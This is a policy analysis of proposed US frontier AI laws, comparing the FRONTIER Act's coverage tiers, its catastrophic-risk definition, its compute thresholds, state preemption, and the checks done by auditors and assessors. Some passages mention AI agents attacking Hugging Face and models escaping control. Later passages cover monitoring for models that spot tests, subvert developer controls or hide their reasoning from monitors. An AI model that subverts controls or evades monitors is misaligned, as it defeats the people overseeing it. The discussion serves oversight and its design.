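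A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models the problem as a race between two players. According to the New Indian Express, the outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all. In some cases both players want to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In others the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. Real governments are more complicated, but this is a good argument for telling China about incidents as well as restricting its access to chips.

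The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the official US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification methods. The two governments could start this work before either agreed to slow down.

### Who would set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. The leader has the most to gain from a limit that keeps every company in its current position. The American Conservative makes the common objection that pacing would hurt new companies and open-source developers, and uses the word "cartel". Competitors who agree to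 slow down also run an antitrust risk, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says existing exemptions only partly cover.

President Trump made a cruder version of the same point. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. If Stigler was right, the labs' request is weak evidence about whether the danger is real, but it is a reason for someone other than the labs to write the limit. Trump also objected that "whoever wins AI wins", and a leader who believes that will accept hardly any slowdown, however well designed.

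The choice of measure also affects who holds power. If Larkspur delays L3's release but keeps using the model itself, it gains a private advantage over its customers, competitors and the government. A limit on training or automated research holds back Larkspur's own abilities too. So delaying release, the mildest of the five measures, may concentrate power the most, unless the company has to tell outsiders what it is using internally.

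### Too little, or too much

Sanders compares the labs to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should "hit the brakes" and not merely ease off the accelerator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, give a more technical reason for stopping. They argue that scientists can't reliably determine what a model might do in future, so regulators who approve models one at a time would be giving "a stamp of approval" to development that remained dangerous. This is a serious problem for capability thresholds, but less of one for a limit on the rate of development, which slows every model whether or not testers have understood it.

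Amodei argues against a moratorium on the grounds that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that safe development is possible. thezvi points out that only the first argument is specific to a pause that some countries don't join, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would show whether he rejects a moratorium because he thinks it can't work or because he doesn't want one.

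Mark Zuckerberg's view that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products is compatible with the first three measures but not the last two. Some opponents of a slowdown would rely on the courts instead, and ChinaTalk's guests discussed whether product liability would be enough. Amodei thinks liability should stay but cannot ensure safety alone.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most thorough case against both pacing and stopping. It predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people have to find uses for new methods and reorganise their work. It argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention, and that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse by deepening problems such as inequality. It recommends that governments reduce their uncertainty and make society more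 resilient. The prediction about the economy may well be right, but AI can do harm before the rest of the economy adopts it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Fist and Khan propose preparing for a slowdown without starting one, by choosing policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Better measurement and verification would fit that description, because they would help a government determine whether it needed a limit or a moratorium, and enforce one if it did.

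## Whom would a federal law cover, and would it replace state laws?

Members of Congress proposed several laws on frontier AI in 2026, but by early December neither chamber appeared to have voted on a bill that sets safety rules for frontier developers. Any such bill has to settle which companies it covers and whether states can keep their own rules.

### The proposals

The most detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft also dealt with schools, jobs and research, so it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split it up for this reason. Eleven bills containing most of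 the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the frontier safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the *FRONTIER Act*.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of automated AI research and weaken the clause on state laws.

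Anthropic has written a bill too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 5 November, describes it as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. The bill turns a policy framework Anthropic published in June into legislative language.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a bipartisan Senate bill might arrive the following week. Two months later, the opinion column *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) said that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating a framework that would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm from their models. Thune is the Republican majority leader, so his involvement matters more than most senators', but no text from these talks appears to be public. Maria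 Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles on 7 October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Two other House Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and were still seeking advice on its text. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November document that proposes a federal hazard scale, is not a bill and has no named author. Kyler also lists narrower bills on shutting models down, controlling AI agents and reporting incidents, as well as the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence.

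### What the midterms change

The Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Bills that the present Congress has not passed will expire in early January, so someone will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democratic committee chairs, likely including Cantwell, will then decide which version gets a hearing. Trahan's version therefore matters more than the July text, although only the July text is available to compare in detail.

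But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, not just a majority, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that if President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. On the figures above, the Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

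Wiblin thinks 60 senators are probably within reach, but overriding a veto would be hard at today's level of concern. He suggests starting with measures popular in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft, and attaching them to bills Congress has to pass anyway. A new House caucus on AI safety has a Republican among its three chairs and more than two dozen members from both parties, but that is too few to supply 31 Republicans. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* welcomes his veto as a barrier to heavy-handed regulation and recommends a narrow bill.

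The election also gives Congress limited guidance on frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of these voters may have been concerned about electricity bills and have no opinion on audits of biological risk. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, notes that the local ballot measures on data centres mostly concerned utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

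To pass in 2027, a federal law will probably need to include something for people who don't want much regulation. The obvious choice is preemption, which means federal law displacing state law, because many AI companies want it and the states keep passing laws.

### Which companies would have to comply

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the three state laws. The developer's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months determine its tier, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

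| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties | Companies likely to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report critical safety incidents | Start-ups with large investments and few sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, if they have crossed the compute threshold |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a framework; have an annual compliance audit; register | Mistral, or Chinese developers such as Moonshot, if they have crossed the compute threshold |
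| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its protections are adequate | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; Microsoft and Amazon if they have crossed the compute threshold |

The last column is an estimate, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used for a model, and none has to publish its spending as the bill defines it. The bill counts spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, including capital costs. A company near a boundary could argue about how much of a data centre's cost belongs to training rather than to serving customers.

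The bill counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates along with its own, so that a rich parent company can't avoid the law by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. However, it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might overlook such an obvious drafting error, but Congress could fix it by adding two words.

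A lab can cross the compute threshold of 10^26 operations for much less than $1 billion. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold costs about $140 million. The lowest tier, which wouldn't require a framework or an auditor, could therefore include companies that are quite small by industry standards.

The tiers have a larger gap at the other end, because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up. A start-up that had spent $6 billion on training in three years but sold only $20 million of services would remain in the lowest tier. If it used its best model only inside the company, it would not have to publish a report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but nobody would check what it was doing to prevent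 one.

Anthropic's June framework would cover Moss. It applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts takes these figures from the framework, so the draft bill's may differ. In the next table, Larkspur had revenue of $900 million last year. Over three years, it had revenue of $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI development.

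| Text | Larkspur | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Large developer | Not covered, because its revenue is below $50 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Large developer, with no adequacy assessment | Lowest tier |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Large developer | Basic duties only |

A revenue test exempts companies that have few customers and so expose few people to their models. That makes sense for misuse by customers, but much less for theft of the weights or loss of control, which can happen before a company has sold anything. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover Moss, though a company with large revenue from other products would then face the stricter rules as soon as it trained one model above the compute threshold.

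Landes reports that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would instead place examiners at companies developing "the most advanced" models, but does not define that term. It would also impose safety standards on AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions, regardless of the contractor's size. A contractor that knowingly concealed a serious risk could be liable for the resulting harm.

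### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most duties in the FRONTIER Act depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows the one in California's SB 53. Both require a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Both also list the same three routes to that harm: a model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

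The FRONTIER Act's clause on weapons covers help that is "not publicly available", where California's covers expert-level help, and it adds cyber weapons to the list. A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step may fall outside California's definition, but under the FRONTIER Act, a model that helped the criminal build the cyber weapon could still present a catastrophic risk.

The June draft did not mention cyber weapons, but it was broader in other ways. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it excluded only lawful activity by the federal government. The July text also excludes information available in a similar form elsewhere, and harm to which the model contributed only slightly.

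The "single incident" condition excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used a model in 500 separate frauds of $10 million each, they would steal $5 billion without meeting the definition. The bill doesn't specify whether a campaign that used one flaw to break into 500 companies would count as one incident or 500.

Property damage is also a narrow measure of loss. An AI agent could shut down a power grid for a week, causing twenty deaths and $3 billion in lost sales for businesses but only $50 million in equipment repairs. A court could reasonably find that this meets neither threshold. The bill also expressly excludes falls in share prices, so a stock market crash would not count.

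The FRONTIER Act's definition leaves out some dangers. It does not include harmful manipulation, which the European code of practice requires companies to assess. It covers automated AI research only if the research leads to one of the listed harms. Its list of weapons omits ordinary explosives, so the definition does not cover a model that helps a person plan an attack with them, however many people the attack might kill.

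The words "not publicly available" in the clause on weapons may cause more trouble than any of these. As in California, a company can't use the exclusion for public information just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information, but the clause on weapons has no such limit. Pennant could argue that its model's help with a pathogen is publicly available because anyone can get the same help from L3, and Larkspur could defend L3 by pointing to Pennant's model. Congress could prevent this by adding the same limit to the clause on weapons.

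Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers for deaths and damage. According to Baker Botts, the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and near-term, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Cato Institute favours numerical thresholds like these because vague wording would let officials punish companies they dislike.

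The numbers in the definition measure the size of the harm but not its likelihood, which makes them less objective than they look. Suppose a model creates a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, but a company or a judge can't determine from the words "foreseeable" and "material" whether a one in 1,000 chance is enough to meet the definition. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The models involved may still have posed a catastrophic risk under the definition, since an attack that does little damage can show that a model could do much more.

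### A threshold that can only rise

Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and set each at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware.

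The computing threshold would often have to fall as algorithms improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer would need only a third as much computing as the year before to produce a model with the same abilities.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same abilities | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33 per cent |
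| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 per cent |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4 per cent |

A model that is just large enough for the law to cover today would take only a ninth as much computing to match in two years (3 × 3 = 9). If L3 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with 10^26 after one year. The law covers only models above that number, so it would not cover the new model, even though that model could help a novice make a weapon just as well as L3 did. At the chip prices used above, the computing cost of a model that needs 10^26 operations today would also fall from $140 million to about $15 million in two years, so many more companies could afford to train one.

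The gap would affect large labs as well. OpenAI would remain a frontier developer because it has trained models above the threshold, but its framework under the bill would have to cover only its frontier models, which would not include a smaller model of equal ability. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The bill counts the computing used to train and modify the small model, but does not clearly count the computing that went into the large one.

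There is a case for letting the threshold rise but not fall. New dangers usually appear first in the largest models, and by the time a small company can match those models, defenders may have had a few years to prepare. A falling threshold would cover universities and small businesses that the sponsors want to exempt. Companies can also plan more easily if an official can't suddenly extend the law to them.

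But this argument depends on the danger fading as defenders adapt. That may happen with cyberattacks, since companies can fix the flaws that a model finds. It is less likely with pathogens, because people can't fix weaknesses in their immune systems the same way. Under the bill's own definition, 50 deaths in 2029 also count the same as 50 deaths today.

Starting the threshold at 10^25 would not solve the problem either, because at a threefold improvement each year, the same abilities would fall below it in about two years and one month. OpenAI asked Congress in September for rules based on capabilities (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Under a rule based only on capabilities, a company would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it, whereas the company knows how much computing it will use before training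 begins. Congress could combine the two approaches by covering models above the compute threshold automatically and letting the official add a smaller model if tests showed that it was equally dangerous.

### What would happen to state laws

Congress can make a federal rule a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling on some subjects. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, section 9 would stop states and cities from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

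The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of section 9. The word "new" could suggest that laws already in force would stay in effect, but the list makes that reading unlikely. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws that protect children, and rules for their own purchases and use of AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, so section 9 should not prevent a similar case.

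The June draft would have preempted a broader range of state laws than section 9, but for less time. It would have displaced state laws on how developers build AI models, with the preemption ending after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Saxena and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Neither subject is among the three in section 9, and the summary of section 9 mentions no expiry date.

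| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's rewrite, as reported in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws on how developers build AI models | Laws on transparency, outside checks and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Only laws less strict than the federal one |
| Duration | Three years unless renewed | No expiry mentioned | Not reported |
| California's SB 53 | Displaced | Displaced | Stricter parts survive |
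| California's training-data law | Displaced | Probably survives | Probably survives |

The June and July versions are easy to confuse. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, correctly described the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft, but that description could suggest that the Act kept the draft's preemption clause unchanged. Saxena's article, written two months after the FRONTIER Act appeared, still describes the draft's three-year clause in the present tense beside the new bill. Anyone who objects that the FRONTIER Act would abolish the training-data law is probably criticising the June draft. The Act also doesn't seem to have the clause ending preemption after three years, so a defence of the Act based on that clause would probably be mistaken.

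Section 9 could also block some future state laws while leaving much more drastic ones in force. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Section 9 would block the independent testing. The powers to shut down models and limit recursive self-improvement might survive, because they don't plainly count as transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A court could still strike them down if it found that they conflicted with the federal scheme.

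Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, and assessments by licensed organisations could start even later. If section 9 took effect on enactment, Larkspur could stop following SB 53 a year before its federal duties began. For a company with revenue of $600 million a year that had spent only $800 million on AI in three years, federal duties would never replace those in SB 53, because it would count as large under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act.

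### One national rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that a single standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Londono (2026) makes the same argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's principles, and calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on the same three subjects as section 9. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to override state laws that address the same frontier risks, according to a summary quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

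The patchwork of state laws is not very troublesome yet, since a company can write one framework for California, New York and Illinois. It may get worse, because Democrats took full control of six more states in November and Newsom's recommendations go well beyond what the other states require. Even so, the paperwork would cost the largest labs little. If 50 separate state filings cost $200,000 each, a company would pay $10 million a year. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the filings would add about 0.3 per cent.

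A better argument for a federal law is that the strictest large state may otherwise set the rule for the whole country, because a lab can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. If California limited automated research, people in Texas would live with the delay or the added safety without having voted for either. The danger from a frontier model also crosses state borders, which is a good reason for Congress to take responsibility for it.

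PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association accepted much of this reasoning on 22 November. The governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to regulate uses of AI in areas they already oversee, such as consumer protection and work. This is fairly close to section 9, which would also put catastrophic risk under federal control and mostly leave uses to the states.

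### A federal minimum

A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for a strong federal floor that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, in a letter published by one of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would follow this approach. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Support for state power therefore comes from both parties.

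A floor protects the public if Congress makes a mistake and can't agree on how to correct it. For example, if dangerous models fell below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a state could regulate them while Congress debated a fix. It is unclear whether a state could do this under the July bill, because a court might decide that such models were no longer "frontier AI" or that Congress had deliberately left them unregulated.

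Deciding which law is stricter can be difficult. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours, sooner than the federal law does, but from fewer companies. Congress could tell courts to compare the laws one provision at a time. The state's deadline would then apply to the companies the state law covers, and the federal deadline would apply to the other companies the federal law covers. Federal health privacy rules work in roughly this way, overriding conflicting state laws unless those laws protect patients' privacy more strictly. But under this approach AI companies would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules, which the sponsors of a single rule want to avoid.

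### State experiments

States can also try ideas before Congress is ready for them, and Congress has already copied some. The FRONTIER Act takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California, and its compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, including the restrictions on auditors' note-taking. Baker Botts says Anthropic's draft also uses language from California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out its law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

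These experiments can show whether auditors get the access they need, what an audit costs and which incident reports are useful, but not which state's rules best prevent catastrophes. If no model causes a disaster in the next five years, California's rules may have worked, or the country may have been lucky. A lab will probably use the same safeguards everywhere, so no state will serve as a comparison group.

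Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so a federal law that barred stricter state rules in 2027 would end the audits before they produced any results. Congress could keep the state laws in force until the federal duties begin, and restore them if the Commerce Department misses its deadlines. It could also require one form and one recipient for incident reports, which would save work with little loss of safety, and still let states demand stronger safeguards.

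## What safety standard would a federal law set, and who would check it?

Illinois's auditors will check whether a company keeps its own safety promises. A federal law could also require someone to judge whether those promises are good enough, but Congress would then have to set the standard and decide who applies it.

### Three kinds of rule

Congress could require each company to follow its own framework, as California does. It could have an agency write minimum requirements for every framework. Or it could have the government publish a scale of hazards with fixed safeguards for each level, as the November proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* recommends.

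If each company only had to follow its own framework, Pennant could release a model identical to Larkspur's L3 with no further safeguards, because Pennant's threshold is a tripling of novices' success. An agency with the power to set minimum requirements could make Pennant lower its threshold to a doubling, but Pennant would still choose its own filters. Under a hazard scale, officials would assign both models the same level, and both companies would need the same filters and security.

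The scale is the most consistent option, but it requires the most knowledge from officials. They would have to decide which safeguards suit a public chatbot and which suit a model that only fifty vetted laboratories can use, and a mistake would affect every company at once. The agency could make minimum requirements weak or strong. Requiring companies to describe their tests would change very little, but requiring them to remove a model's refusals before testing it, and to report the uncertainty in the results, would improve the frameworks even if nobody could agree how much uplift is too much.

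### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act leaves the frameworks to the companies, has an official set minimum requirements for them, and adds outside checks. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, this would happen in three steps:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing assessors. The official reviews the minimum requirements at least once a year.
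2. Within a year of enactment, large developers publish a framework, start following it and hire an outside auditor. They repeat the audit every year.
3. Within a year of the first licence, very large developers hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months on whether their protections are adequate.

The minimum requirements must address every subject that the bill requires a framework to cover, including thresholds, internal use, security for model weights and responses to incidents. It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could use the requirements to set a threshold. The bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow, so a company would probably go to court over a rule that set a numerical threshold. The bill also has a drafting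 gap. The summary treats the minimum requirements as binding, but the section on frameworks doesn't mention them, and the fines are for violating that section.

The yearly audit covers only compliance, like the one in Illinois. The maximum fine is $1 million, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so breaking a promise for a year could cost $365 million. If Larkspur saved $100 million a year by skipping a safeguard its framework promised, it would lose money on average if its chance of being caught exceeded about 27 per cent.

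An IVO makes an adequacy assessment, which covers the company's framework, its governance and how it monitors and reduces risk, including risk from internal use. The company must give the IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften it before the government reads it.

Suppose an IVO finds that Larkspur's filters are too weak and recommends better ones. Larkspur has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Larkspur must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary of the report with a redacted copy.

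But if Larkspur answers that it will do nothing, it doesn't seem to break any rule that carries a fine. The bill lets courts fine a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government, but not for having inadequate protections. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, which may help, but the list of offences doesn't refer to those rules. The government might therefore have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent and use its emergency powers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants Congress to add ways of making companies close such gaps earlier. This seems the most important change to the bill, since without it a company could answer the law's strictest assessment with a letter and leave its protections as they are.

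### When benefits outweigh the risk

The IVO must judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as protection good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose L3 would bring $40 billion of benefits a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, a round figure somewhat below the one US agencies use, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. L3 then passes if its yearly chance of causing the pandemic is below one in 250. Three IVOs might do the calculation like this:

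| Assessor | Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected loss | Benefits counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First IVO | One in 1,000 | $10 billion | $40 billion | Pass |
| Second IVO | One in 100 | $100 billion | $40 billion | Fail |
| Third IVO | One in 1,000 | $10 billion | $2 billion, because customers could get the rest from a rival's model | Fail |

Nobody could prove the first or second IVO wrong, because no AI model has ever caused a pandemic and a laboratory trial can't show how many people would try to start one. The third IVO reasonably asks whether to count benefits that people would have had anyway, which the bill doesn't specify. Forecasting a new model's benefits is also a job for economists, and the company will know the most about its likely sales and have the most to gain from a high estimate.

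Even with perfect estimates, the standard has odd results. If L3's benefits were $400 billion, Larkspur could lawfully accept a nearly one-in-25 chance each year of killing a million people. By the first IVO's calculation, L3 would also pass without a $200 million safeguard that would halve the risk and prevent $5 billion of expected loss. Because assessors judge each model on its own, ten models could each pass with a risk of one in 1,000 and together create a risk of about one in 100.

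There are good reasons to count benefits, though. Drug regulators approve treatments with severe side effects if the disease is worse. A model that finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do may prevent more harm than it causes, so a rule that ignored benefits could make the world more dangerous. But a drug trial measures benefits and harms in the same patients, and a patient can refuse the drug, whereas the pandemic would also kill people who had never used L3.

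Congress could keep the comparison and also require developers to take any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Larkspur would then have to buy the $200 million safeguard no matter how profitable L3 was. British workplace safety law has used roughly this standard for decades.

### A cap on risk

A cap would limit the chance of a catastrophe, whatever the benefits. American nuclear regulators, for example, use a guideline that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

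A cap on risk would remove the argument over benefits, and assessors who disagree about the risk could sometimes still reach the same verdict. If the law allowed a yearly chance of one in 10,000, all three IVOs would fail L3, because their estimates are all above that limit. If it allowed one in 300, they would again disagree about whether L3 passed. The government could also divide a total allowed risk among companies, so that the combined risk from ten models didn't exceed it.

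Nuclear engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable records, so an assessor who reports a chance of one in 10,000 is mostly guessing. A cap would also block a model whose risk was slightly above it, even if the model's benefits were enormous. Congress or an agency could still usefully state how much risk the public should bear, since an IVO will otherwise make that choice in private. The assessor could use the number as a guide without having to calculate the risk precisely.

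### Safety cases

Google DeepMind already requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, before a broad release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so even with a safety case, someone has to set the standard for what is unacceptable.

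On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and pause a run automatically when monitors detect something dangerous. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or public use.

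Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, is now conducting an outside assessment at OpenAI that shows how such an argument can work. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that models don't subvert them even in hard tests, that models haven't attempted to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The claim about detection matters most, because the absence of known attempts proves much less if a model can hide its reasoning. An assessor who sees how the claims depend on each other knows where to look for the weakest one, which a list of test scores wouldn't reveal.

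A company writing a safety case may decide that its system is safe and then collect arguments for that conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the hazard, and that the independent adviser had not properly checked their work.

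OpenAI had begun using safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its own staff and board committee oversee these reviews. A law could use the same format but give the decision to someone else, for example by requiring a very large developer to submit a safety case to its IVO before each stage.

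### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | Access | Who chooses and pays | Skill and staff | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The company does both, but the fee can't depend on the result | Auditing skill and some technical expertise | The company may ban notes and copies |
| IVO | Similar, for continuous assessment | The company chooses among licensed IVOs and would presumably pay | Must judge biology, hacking and loss of control | Restrictions must be narrow, and the IVO reports any that limit its work |
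| Embedded evaluator | Up to roughly what the company's own risk staff see | The company chooses; it pays some evaluators, while others may use their own funds | Very skilled, but few people | Outsiders have access for months |
| Resident government examiner | Whatever the law compels | The government chooses; taxes or industry fees could pay | The government must compete with the labs for staff | Examiners can have security clearances, but a hacked agency could expose several labs |
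| Federal testing centre | Models before release, often with weaker safeguards | The government pays, but companies take part voluntarily | Skilled at finding flaws, but very small | Can test in classified settings |

### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has largely done so for one evaluator, METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly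 dispute the redactions.

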